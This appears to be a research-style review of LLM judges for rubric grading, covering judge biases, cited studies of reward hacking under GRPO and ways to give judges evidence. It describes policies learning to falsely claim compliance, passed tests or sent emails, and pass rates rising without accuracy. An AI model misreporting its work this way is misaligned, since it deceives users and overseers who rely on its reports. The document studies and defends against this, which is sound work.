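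If a judge has a 9/54, or one in six, chance (d) of catching each error, a reply with one error would pass "contains no errors" 83% of the time, and a reply with three errors would pass 58% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because Son and colleagues looked at judges' written feedback on whole answers, not at verdicts on a criterion. Newer models would probably catch more of these errors because the facts are public, but being newer would not help them catch a false statement about what an assistant did on a private server.

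The judges did better when they were given the altered answer next to the original, with GPT-4o identifying 26 of the errors and Claude 32. But they also gave invented reasons for preferring one answer in 13 and 16 cases respectively, so a judge's explanation is poor evidence that it found the real problem.

Peng and colleagues told the human annotators for RuVerBench to pass an item only if they had positive evidence that the output met it, not merely because they saw no violation. For a prohibition on an agent's behaviour, such as "does not delete any files", this evidence could be a complete trace with no deletion in it. A judge that sees only the agent's final message can't rule out a deletion just because the message doesn't mention one.

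A judge asked to list errors may instead report some that aren't there, as the false alarms reported by Kumar and colleagues suggest. An auditor should therefore test a prohibition in the exact form the judge will see, with some replies that break it and some that don't.

### Confident wording and invented references

A judge that takes a claim as proof will probably be influenced by how firmly the reply states it. Researchers can test this by changing the wording without changing how correct the answer is.

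*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), an early test, added hedges such as "I'm not sure" to answers written by GPT-4 and asked judges to mark them right or wrong against a reference answer. Llama 3 8B, a small model, passed 95.0% of the correct answers without hedges but only 47.8% with them. Its pass rate for incorrect answers also fell, from 53.2% to 12.8%. Its balanced accuracy changed little, from 0.709 to 0.675, so the hedges mainly made it stricter about all answers. The larger Llama 3 70B passed 94.8% of the correct answers without hedges and 91.8% with them.

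Phrases that expressed certainty didn't help answers pass. Llama 3 8B passed 90.1% of the correct answers when they sounded certain, slightly fewer than when they were worded plainly. These judges were given the reference answer, so a lack of evidence can't explain the effect. A judge may be sensitive to tone even on items it could check.

References to authority seem more likely to mislead judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues that fake references sway both human and model judges. To test this on newer judges, Yin and colleagues made 500 pairs in addition to those with certain and hesitant wording. In these, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, and the right answer cited nothing.

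| Judge | Right choices when the wrong answer sounds certain | Right choices when it cites invented sources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the invented citations left Gemma barely able to pick the right answer. Both sets of pairs come from TruthfulQA, which suggests that the judges often knew the fact and chose the wrong answer anyway. Yin and colleagues didn't report scores for the same pairs without the added wording, so we can't tell exactly how much effect a citation has. But confident tone alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 20 points or more for every judge.

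If a criterion says "supports its claims with sources", a judge that can't look the sources up may give credit for invented ones, and then also trust the claims attached to them. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) found a related weakness in seven models that were not acting as judges. The models hallucinated more often when the material included a citation, real or invented, than when the same material had none. The prestige of the cited journal or conference made almost no difference.

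Tone affects how models judge long documents too. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, once in a confident style and once in a hesitant one, with instructions not to change the scientific content. Six models then reviewed both versions and consistently favoured the confident one.

That result may come more from judges penalizing hedging than from judges rewarding confidence. The hesitant versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, against 1.5 in the originals, while the confident versions stayed much closer to the originals. The hesitant versions also scored somewhat lower on an automatic check of factual consistency, so the rewriting may have weakened some claims as well as their wording.

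Judges don't always reward confident but wrong answers. In *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a panel of judges rated explanations of investment decisions. Honest explanations averaged 4.35 points, while long, confident but wrong ones averaged 1.44. The panel caught bad reasoning when it could read the reasoning, but it also scored short, correct explanations within 0.1 points of the wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the judges disliked the short style or wanted explanations that covered more.

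Tone is just as hard to isolate in single examples. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a model that gave the lowest marks to a job applicant who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively". Its explanation cited a lack of detail. "I try to" sounds tentative, but the answer is also vague, so either could explain the marks.

None of these experiments varied a claim about a completed action, such as "I have emailed the finance team". The closest evidence comes from *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers. Across all judges, wrongly accepted tasks outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as a success. These counts don't show whether the judges relied on the agents' claims or overlooked what was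 missing. One could test this for C4 by taking replies from runs in which no email went out and comparing the verdicts on versions with "I have emailed the finance team", with "I think the email went out", and with no mention of the email.

### Whether a better prompt helps

A prompt can help when the judge already has the information it needs and isn't using it. Yin and colleagues warned their judges about invented authority before the judges compared the answers. The share of right choices rose from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 71.2% to 82.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma. The warning contained no facts about the questions, so the judges must already have been able to answer many of them.

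Asking the judge to review its own decision afterwards worked less well than the warning. The review corrected 28 of the 106 mistakes Opus had made on these pairs, while the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, the judge recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but concluded that its original choice was unbiased because the answer was still relevant to the question.

Another approach makes the judge collect its evidence before scoring. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that cues of confidence and length could sway judges even between identical summaries. Their remedy has the judge write a note on each criterion, quoting passages from the source, and then score the summaries only from those notes, which it can't change. This made the judges' choices more stable. They warn that reasoning through the criteria one by one, without fixing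 the evidence, still lets the judge justify a choice that a cue has influenced. On C4, a blind judge could quote only the assistant's own claim. The note wouldn't settle the item, but it would let an auditor see that the pass rested only on that claim.

A simpler approach is to ask the judge to be stricter, which Peng and colleagues tested on a fifth of RuVerBench. The strict prompt told the judge to pass an output only if it met the criterion explicitly and completely, and to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, with the judges ordered from strongest to weakest on coding.

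| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −4.0 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −2.9 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.4 | +11.8 |

On coding, the strict prompt helped the three weaker judges and hurt the three stronger ones. On research reports, it hurt four of the six and helped the other two by at most one point. Perhaps the weaker judges had been too lenient with the coding agents, while the stronger ones began to fail work that deserved a pass. The smaller changes may be noise. If the subset had the same proportions as the full benchmark, only about 29 of its coding cases deserved a fail, and changing the verdict on one of them would move the score by nearly two points.

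The judge could check all of these items from the supplied material, so the experiment doesn't show how a strict prompt affects an item like C4. The prompt's wording gives little reason to expect an improvement. In the VAT reply, the assistant states explicitly and completely that it emailed the finance team, so a judge could follow the strict prompt exactly and still pass the reply.

A developer could go further and tell the judge to pass C4 only if something other than the reply's own claim confirms it. A judge that sees only the reply would then fail C4 on both Monday and Tuesday. On the earlier 100 replies, this instruction would replace the trusting judge's 20 false passes with 80 false fails. This would be worthwhile only if a false pass did more than four times as much harm as a false fail. The developer also couldn't compare assistants on C4, since they would all score zero.

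## What happens when unchecked verdicts are used for revision or training

A developer who only reports scores can correct a wrong verdict later. If the developer trains on the scores, or asks the assistant to revise its response based on the judge's complaints, the wrong verdict can change the model or its work, which is harder to undo.

### How a false claim earns more reward

Suppose the assistant has edited invoice.py without running the tests, and the new code would fail three of the 42. It could honestly write "I haven't run the tests" or falsely write "All 42 tests pass", with the rest of the reply unchanged. Neither reply meets C3, so a judge that ran the tests would give both the same score. A judge that takes claims as proof would pass the false reply on C3 and fail the honest one, which would then score lower by a sixth of the marks.

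If the developer samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the user gets the false one. Unlike reinforcement learning, this selection doesn't change the model, so it may well write an honest reply next time.

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model in training, called the policy, writes several replies to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The advantage of reply i is

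Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the group's average and s is the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose six replies differ only in the sentence about the tests, which is false in one reply and honest in the other five. The false reply scores 6/6 and the others 5/6, which gives advantages of about +2.24 and −0.45. The policy therefore becomes more likely to claim that the tests passed. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, but the policy must occasionally write the false sentence, because training can only reinforce what the policy produces.

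Giving C3 a small weight, such as 1% of the marks, wouldn't help here. C3 is the only difference between the replies, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight and leaves the advantages unchanged. In practice, replies differ on other criteria too, and then the weight matters.

This reward doesn't encourage the assistant to run the tests either. An assistant that ran them and reported three failures would lose the mark, while one that skipped them and claimed success would keep it.

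### A policy that vouched for its own answers

Liu and Wang saw similar behaviour when they used several reward systems to train the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy wrote six replies to each training prompt under GRPO. They then tested the trained policies on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions, such as word limits, a program can check. They counted how many responses ended with a summary or self-assessment, and how many of those endings included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions.

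The table also shows the strict IFEval score, which is the percentage of prompts where the response followed every instruction, and the score on Arena-Hard, where a model judges answers to difficult user requests. The two ReVeR rows differ in how Liu and Wang trained the model that writes the rubrics.

| Reward used in training | Closing summaries | Claims of compliance | Strict IFEval | Arena-Hard |
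|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 10 | 1 | 72.1 | 52.9 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 133 | 56 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 17 | 1 | 75.0 | 56.0 |
| ReVeR, distilled rubric writer | 15 | 2 | 76.0 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer with added reinforcement learning | 23 | 2 | 76.0 | 56.0 |

With the Rubric-ARM reward, the policy's responses contained far more claims of compliance but complied less. Its Arena-Hard score rose by 9.1 points, but only 2.5 after adjusting for style, so much of the apparent improvement came from presentation.

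The added text caused much of the drop in the IFEval score. A closing assurance can itself break an instruction, such as one about how the reply must end. A looser version of the score also tests each response without its first line, its last line and its markdown emphasis. The policy scored 75.4 on that version, slightly above the base policy's 74.5.

On MulDimIF, another test of instruction following, 228 of the policy's 1,200 responses said they complied with the instructions, compared with 14 for the base policy. The policy also failed 63% of the rules about capital letters, up from 4%. The policy trained with Rubric-RM failed 34% of these rules while claiming compliance far less often, so self-certification can't fully explain the failures.

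A program could have checked all of these instructions from the response alone, so the experiment shows what a policy can learn from a judge that doesn't check, even when checking is possible. Extending the result to outside facts such as the sent email is an inference. It seems reasonable, because a careful reader could catch a false claim about a word limit by counting, while nothing in the VAT reply contradicts its claim about the email. But the experiment didn't include training an assistant that could send emails or run tests and then misreport having done so.

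The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of letting a judge run code. Rubric-ARM compares replies in pairs while ReVeR scores them one at a time, and the two systems write different rubrics. Rubric-RM's judge also only reads replies, yet its policy hardly ever claimed compliance. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so another run with the Rubric-ARM reward might have turned out differently.

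The training method may also matter. Liu and Wang also used the Rubric-ARM reward to pick the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, and trained the policy to prefer the best. The strict IFEval score rose slightly, to 73.9. Under GRPO, the judge keeps scoring new replies from the policy, so the policy has more chances to learn what the judge rewards.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and padding among the known ways to exploit rubric rewards. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better.

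### When the pass rate rises and accuracy doesn't

Arithmetic shows the effect clearly because researchers can use an answer key to check whether the policy improved. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports training Gemma-3-12B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with a reward based on the model's own judgments of its solutions. In three of five runs, the share of solutions the judge passed rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed between 23% and 25%. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly.

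The new solutions also misled a different judge, Qwen3-4B, which regraded three of the runs. In the two where the pass rate had risen, the share of wrong solutions that it passed rose from 34.5% to 61.7% and 63.8%. A second judge that only reads the reply may therefore give little protection.

A verifier that solved each problem itself passed only about 0.5% of the wrong solutions, and its pass rate stayed within one problem of the true accuracy. Using it didn't reliably improve the policy's arithmetic, but it kept the score from rising when accuracy didn't. This works because the question determines the answer, which isn't true of C4.

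Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the same process over time on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three members of their stronger panel rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
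| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the whole panel rejected most of the newly earned passes. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with that judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the medical questions.

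The stronger and weaker judges made similar kinds of mistakes. In 36% of the cases, the judge had passed a compound criterion after finding only some of its parts, which is another reason to split such criteria before training.

The panel also judges only from the text, so a policy that learned to claim it had sent emails when it hadn't could still look fine by this measure.

### Rewarding coverage without checking accuracy

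A stronger judge still leaves a problem if the rubric mostly rewards a reply for mentioning things. Mahmoud and colleagues found that factual correctness declined even when they trained with the stronger judge. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far correctness can fall and tested a remedy.

One study compares rubric coverage to recall, the share of the desired content that a reply includes. Coverage does not measure precision, which the study defines as the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with several rewards, and GPT-5.4 graded the results.

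| Training reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Factual correctness (1–7) | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 4.90 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.77 | 3.1% |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.76 | 4.3% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 4.81 | 68.0% |

Training on coverage alone made the replies nearly four times as long. On one science question, the policy correctly calculated the work done by a force as 2π, then added a step labeled as verification that wrongly claimed the force was conservative. That would make the work zero, contradicting the answer the step was supposed to verify, but the policy kept its original answer.

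Adding criteria is a common defence against reward hacking. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this when training models to follow instructions. Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria, one requiring every part of the reply to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct and supported. These barely changed precision and did not improve factual correctness.

One likely reason is that such a criterion is all or nothing. Once a reply contains one error, further errors don't lower its score, and if the judge misses the errors, the reply passes. Ryu and colleagues also applied general standards of necessity and correctness to each sentence separately, and combined the resulting precision with coverage. GPT-5.4 then preferred the policy's reply to the base model's 44.0% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the whole-reply criteria.

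Their own remedy, FORK, combines precision P and coverage R into a single reward, 2PR/(P + R) in the version shown in the table. To determine which sentences are necessary, FORK gives each criterion one unit of credit, split among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns nothing extra.

Suppose a ten-sentence reply has six necessary and correct sentences and covers 60% of the rubric. It scores 0.60 under both rewards. If the policy adds ten more sentences, only one of them necessary and correct, and coverage rises to 65%, the coverage reward rises to 0.65. FORK's reward falls to about 0.46, because precision is now 7/20.

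FORK brought factual correctness back close to the base model's level but not above it. It also relies on a model to decide whether each sentence is correct without looking anything up. On a sample of 40 replies, that model's correctness verdicts correlated at 0.70 with the majority vote of three leading models. FORK discourages a policy from adding doubtful claims, but if the grader believed the sentence about the email, that sentence would count as necessary and correct and would raise the reward.

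A developer can look for weaknesses like these before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes replies that earn full marks despite a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. The system then revises the rubric to catch it. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric that only checks whether a reply names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to a reply that places Paris in Asia. The method depends on the judge having the relevant fact, as it does for Paris, so it wouldn't work for C4.

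### Revising on a blind judge's feedback

Feedback can do damage even when it is used only for revision and not for training, and in revision false fails can be as harmful as false passes. If a judge fails C4 on Monday, when the email did go out, an assistant trying to fix the problem may send a second one. A judge that relies on an outdated VAT rate could lead the assistant to replace a correct 23% with 21%.

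Kumar and colleagues tested revision on instruction following, question answering and arithmetic. A model answered, a judge listed the defects it found, and the model revised its answer. An automatic checker then scored the revision, so the judge didn't grade revisions based on its own feedback.

The blind judge lacked different information in each test. On instruction following (IFEval), it received only the response, without the user's instruction or a list of the types of constraint that might apply. On question answering (HaluEval), it received the question and the answer but not the source text. On arithmetic (GSM8K), it received the worked solution but not the problem.

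| After one round | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's feedback | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's feedback | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| True report of defects | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The instruction-following column gives the share of constraints met, and the other columns give the share of correct answers. The true report came from the checker. For questions and arithmetic, the report indicated only that an answer was wrong, without identifying the defect.

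On instruction following, the blind judge's feedback led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken constraints, the judge had wrongly flagged 185 as unmet. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while editing for other reasons.

Most judges see at least the user's request, so withholding the whole instruction is a severe test. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on 300 responses. The judge saw the request without its constraints, as if these were in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points, and two repeats gave almost the same result.

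Responses met fewer constraints with each round of feedback from a judge that saw only the response. Across the same 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two, and 68.3% after three. In a separate run, acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the first-round loss from 10.1 points to 3.8.

The evidence is weaker for the other two tasks. On question answering, blind feedback did about as badly as a bare request to revise. On arithmetic, the drop from 88% to 85% could be noise, and a bare request to revise did far more harm. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its work by rereading an instruction, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so it may change a correct answer.

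Giving the judge the missing material didn't guarantee an improvement, because its complaints also had to be right. Informed feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in the table, still left arithmetic slightly below its starting point. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed feedback improved all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, and blind feedback lowered all three.

None of these experiments involved a claim about a completed action, where even a fair complaint could cause trouble. If the complaint is that the reply doesn't show the tests passing, the assistant can run the tests or just add a sentence saying they passed without running them. A judge that sees only the reply would accept either.

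### How often to check

Checking every claim may cost too much, but a developer can check a random sample. Suppose a false claim gains 1 point over an honest admission if nobody checks it and loses L points if somebody does. If the developer checks a share q of claims, the expected gain from a false claim is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − q(1 + L).

False claims stop paying once q exceeds 1/(1 + L). If L is 4, the developer has to check more than 20% of claims.

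Ordinary rubric scoring sets L to 0, because a reply fails C3 whether it honestly admits the problem or makes a false claim about the tests that a check exposes. The false claim therefore has a higher expected score than the admission at any checking rate below 100%. To get L = 4, the developer has to deduct four times the value of the item, for example with a separate, negatively weighted criterion for reporting something that didn't happen.

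The calculation assumes that every check gives the right answer, that the policy can't predict which claims the developer will check, and that training follows the average reward. It also treats each claim separately and the honest reply's score as fixed.

If a check catches a share d of the false claims it examines, the required checking rate rises to 1/(d(1 + L)). With d = 0.8 and L = 4, the rate is 25%. Predictable checks are a bigger problem. If the developer always verifies test results and never checks sent emails, false claims about emails will still be rewarded, however many tests the developer runs.

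GRPO can also weaken the penalty. If six replies would otherwise tie but one makes a false claim, that reply's advantage is about +2.24 if nobody checks the claim and −2.24 if a check exposes it. The size of the penalty, L, doesn't affect these values because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The developer would then have to check more than half of the claims to discourage false ones. If the developer leaves out the division, as the method allows, the threshold returns to 20%.

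## Rewriting the criterion and giving the judge the missing evidence

The easiest way to fix a criterion that depends on an outside fact is to write the fact into it. Changing "The VAT rate is correct" to "The reply states that the VAT rate is 23%" lets a judge with no information about Irish tax fail a reply that states 21%. Whoever writes the rubric still has to look up the rate, but only once.

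### Writing the fact into the item

C5 needs a source, a date and a rule about which forms of the answer to accept. C6's author first has to choose which guidance counts. Suppose the author meant the company's own invoicing policy, which requires any message about a tax correction to identify the affected invoices.

| | C5 | C6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording | The VAT rate is correct | The reply follows the most recent guidance |
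| New wording | The reply states that the corrected calculation uses a standard VAT rate of 23% | The reply says which invoices the correction affects |
| Source | Section 46 of Ireland's Value-Added Tax Consolidation Act 2010 | Section 4 of the company's invoicing policy, version of 1 September 2026 |
| Valid for | Tax falling due since 1 March 2021; last checked on 7 October 2026 | Replies written while this version applies |
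| Accept | "23 per cent", "0.23", or multiplying the net price by 1.23 | A range of dates or a list of invoice numbers |
| Fail | Any other rate, or no rate | No mention of which invoices |

The VAT reply fails both new items because it gives the wrong rate and doesn't say which invoices the correction affects. A judge that reads carefully but accepts the assistant's claims would now give it four out of six instead of full marks. The correct score is three, and the remaining one-mark difference comes from C4, which rewording can't fix.

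The new items are also narrower than the old ones. An assistant could write 23% in its reply, leave 21% in invoice.py, and still pass C5. It could also list the wrong invoices and still pass C6. The judge would have to look at the files to catch either mistake.

*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this repair to a whole benchmark of 203 research tasks in Chinese and English, with 4,014 criteria written by experts. The experts had to check each fact against an authoritative source and specify units, dates and tolerances, so that the judge wouldn't need to browse the web. About 40% of the criteria name a particular number, event or document.

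The guidelines illustrate this with two fictional subscription plans. One item requires the reply to state that Plan A costs 20 US dollars a month as of 30 June 2026. Separate items require the reply to name the official pricing page as its source and to recommend one of the plans. When a request asks for "about 100 words", the guidelines suggest accepting 80 to 120.

*DeepRubric* (2026) puts the supporting evidence in the text of each factual criterion, along with the requirement. This may help with a judge that has learned Ireland's old rate, since the criterion would include the sentence of law that sets the rate at 23%.

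Judges still make mistakes on criteria like these. Wang and colleagues compared 11 judge configurations with expert verdicts on 402 criteria. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort, agreed with the experts 84.25% of the time. The experts disagreed with each other on 65 criteria before discussing them, so some were hard to apply even with the facts supplied. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99.0% of the criteria but was right on only 75.62%. Nobody graded the same replies without the facts, so these figures don't show how much the facts helped.

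*ResearchRubrics* gives a reason for caution about having a model rewrite hundreds of old items. Its experts had added short examples in brackets to their criteria, which raised agreement between judges and people by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model rewrote the criteria with further qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by about 0.2, for instance from 0.760 to 0.564, probably because the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. Filling in one missing number is a smaller job, but a model that does it from memory could write 21%. A person should therefore compare each new item with the old one and with its source.

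### When the written-in fact is wrong for the reply

Writing a fact into the criterion works badly when several answers are acceptable. If a user asks for accounting software under €25 a month, a reply that recommends a suitable product will fail a criterion that requires a different, equally good one. If the rubric's author loosens the criterion to "recommends a product that costs less than €25 a month", the judge again needs the price of whatever product the reply names.

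Wang and colleagues make items about particular examples optional unless the user asked for those examples, and they grade the comparison and the user's constraints separately. A rubric author could also list several suitable products with their prices and the date of the price check. A reply that names an unlisted product should go to someone who can look up the price, because the product may still be within budget.

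Facts also change. All the *LifeSearch* evaluations took place within a few days in August 2026, so the same facts applied to every system, but anyone who reuses the criteria next year will have to check them again. The "valid for" row in the table above is a reminder to do so. It also protects old replies, such as one about an invoice from January 2021, from being judged by facts from a different period.

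An item is most harmful when its author got the fact wrong, because all judges that follow it make the same mistake, while judges without the fact may make different ones. If C5 wrongly required 21%, training on the resulting verdicts would make the model more likely to give that rate.

Such errors can be common. In a clinical benchmark built with a language model's help, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute (cited in Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*). One way to find these errors is to look for items that most good replies fail. Wang and colleagues did this with whole tasks, checking the rubric for flaws wherever scores were unusually low.

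A careful judge can also expose an outdated answer key. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes AI judges at the job site Indeed that checked whether generated text matched job adverts and résumés. Under stricter instructions, the judge's agreement with human labels on job details fell from 95.6% to 82.1%. A review of the disputed cases then confirmed that 67 samples had outdated labels. When a judge disagrees with the answer key, somebody should check the source before assuming the judge is wrong.

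### How much of the source to attach

A fact written into a criterion covers a single point that the author foresaw. A criterion such as "The summary makes no claim that the article doesn't support" would need a fact for every claim a summary might make, so it is easier to give the judge the article.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much of a source the judge needs. They used 166 answers from RAGTruth and presented the same source in several ways. In the table below, a false alarm is a complaint about an answer that contains no errors.

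| What the judge received | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The three source sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| The whole source, with numbered sentences and a citation required for each complaint | About 92.2% | 2.88 |
| A graph linking claims to evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | About 18 |

Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the nearest sentences, which made up 11% of the source, and it kept 98% of its recall. But false alarms rose, so the result missed the target they had set in advance. When they gave the judge everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

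Choosing sentences by their similarity to the claim could mislead the judge on C5. The reply mentions a standard rate of 21%, and the most similar passage in the Act is about the temporary cut to 21 per cent in 2020. A judge given only that passage might pass the reply. For a short source like section 46, it is safer to attach the whole section and state when the tax fell due.

Mixing the true source with two, five or ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing it with the wrong source, a plausible document of the right type and length, was much worse because it caused the rise in false alarms described earlier. The wrong source also raised the share of errors found from 60.7% to 76.1%, because the judge flagged more text and some of it happened to be wrong. Counting only the errors found would therefore make the wrong source look helpful. The right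 source raised the share to 92.3%, with fewer false alarms.

The judge also needs a definition of what counts as an error. In a test of every combination of these inputs, the source produced all of the improvement in recall, while a list of requirements removed the most false alarms, about 3.6 per error-free answer. Showing the judge the user's question didn't improve recall or reduce false alarms. Kumar and colleagues separated these effects only after their planned analysis had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. It fits the advice to attach the rule along with the document, for instance "the rate must be the one in force when the tax fell due" along with section 46.

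### Getting the judge to use the source

A judge given the right document may still not check the text against it carefully. Qi and colleagues replaced a single overall question with a fixed procedure in which the judge lists the claims in the text, checks each one against the source document, records the result, and then gives a verdict. This still takes one call to the model. With GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.1% on whether the text attributed facts correctly, and from 79.2% to 89.2% on whether the skills it mentioned were relevant. Accuracy hardly changed on whether the text promised too much, where there was less to look up.

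Requiring a quotation for each finding makes the judge's work easier to check. A program can search the source for the quoted words, as Qi and colleagues do when they estimate how much to trust a verdict. They count a quotation as genuine if about 80% of it matches the source. The search catches invented evidence but not poor reasoning, because a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the finding.

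In Kumar and colleagues' test on summaries of long documents, asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though the restatements were mostly faithful.

### Why a reference answer can help or hurt

Many developers already have a reference answer for each task and may give it to the judge in place of the source. Whether this works depends on how many different answers are acceptable.

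Kumar and colleagues tried it on the news summaries mentioned earlier, where each article came with a human-written summary. The judge had to find the faulty sentences in other summaries of the same articles. Precision here is the share of flagged sentences that were faulty.

| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the summary under review | 0.565 | 54.4% | 80% |
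| The human reference summary | 0.552 | 53.5% | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 73.9% | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 57.9% | 70% |

Giving the judge the article raised precision by 19.5 points. Adding the reference summary removed 16 of those points (82%), even though the reference was correct and the judge still had the article. Two more runs gave almost the same balanced accuracies for the conditions with a reference.

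A summary leaves out most of its article, and two good summaries leave out different things. A sentence saying that a fire started in the kitchen may be true even if the reference summary omits that detail. A judge that compares the two summaries will find no support for the sentence and may flag it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the reference had so much influence because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long article, but they didn't test this.

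When a question has only one correct answer, a response that doesn't match the reference answer is usually wrong. On HaluEval, a set of such factual questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without evidence, 0.852 with the background passage, and 0.919 with the reference answer. Giving the judge both raised accuracy by about 0.05 over the passage alone. Part of the reference's advantage came from correct answers that repeated it, which even a careless judge would pass. But the judge also caught more of the wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%).

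So "23%" is a good reference for C5, but a model reply would be a poor one for C2. C2 requires the assistant to say plainly what it changed, and there are many ways to do that. If a developer still wants to show the judge a model reply, the instructions should say that it is one example among many and that differing from it isn't a fault. None of these experiments tested whether such an instruction works.

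A wrong reference has less predictable effects. Shah and colleagues cite a finding by Lee and colleagues (2026) that judges often ignore a wrong reference answer. If the reference for C5 gave 21%, a judge that had memorized 23% might ignore it while another judge followed it. That could protect some correct replies, but would also make the scores depend on which facts each judge has memorized.

### An official record with something missing

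An official record can mislead a judge if it is incomplete, even when every entry is correct. Suppose a company's table of VAT changes omits the return to 23% in March 2021. The last entry would then be the cut to 21%, and a judge might take that as the current rate even if it were also given the Act.

Shah and colleagues built a test for this problem using Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that set out many of the internet's technical standards. The RFCs' publisher keeps an index of which RFC replaced which, so the researchers didn't need anyone to label the answers. They chose 48 replacements and, for each one, wrote a question about which document covered a topic on a given date and paired it with answers like these.

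| Type | What the answer cites | Correct verdict | Bad habit it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312 for October 2026, although RFC 6342 replaced it in August 2011 | Flag as replaced | Passing everything |
| Control | RFC 6342 for October 2026 | Pass | Flagging everything |
| Date control | RFC 6312 for a date before August 2011 | Pass | Flagging old documents whatever the date |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updated without replacing | Pass | Flagging any document that has a newer one beside it |

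In an early trial, the date controls showed that Qwen 2.5 32B was objecting to old documents without comparing dates. It caught 42 of the 48 faults but also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. Adding two worked examples to its prompt reduced those false alarms to 5.

Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge named the cited document and gave as its reason that another document had replaced it. Without this rule, the results would have been misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 complained about 19 of the 48 controls, but none of the complaints concerned whether the document was still in force. In the trial, when Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, it complained about all 24 faults but gave the right reason for only 11.

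In the main experiment, the judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. In some conditions the judge also saw a line from a record stating whether the cited document was in force.

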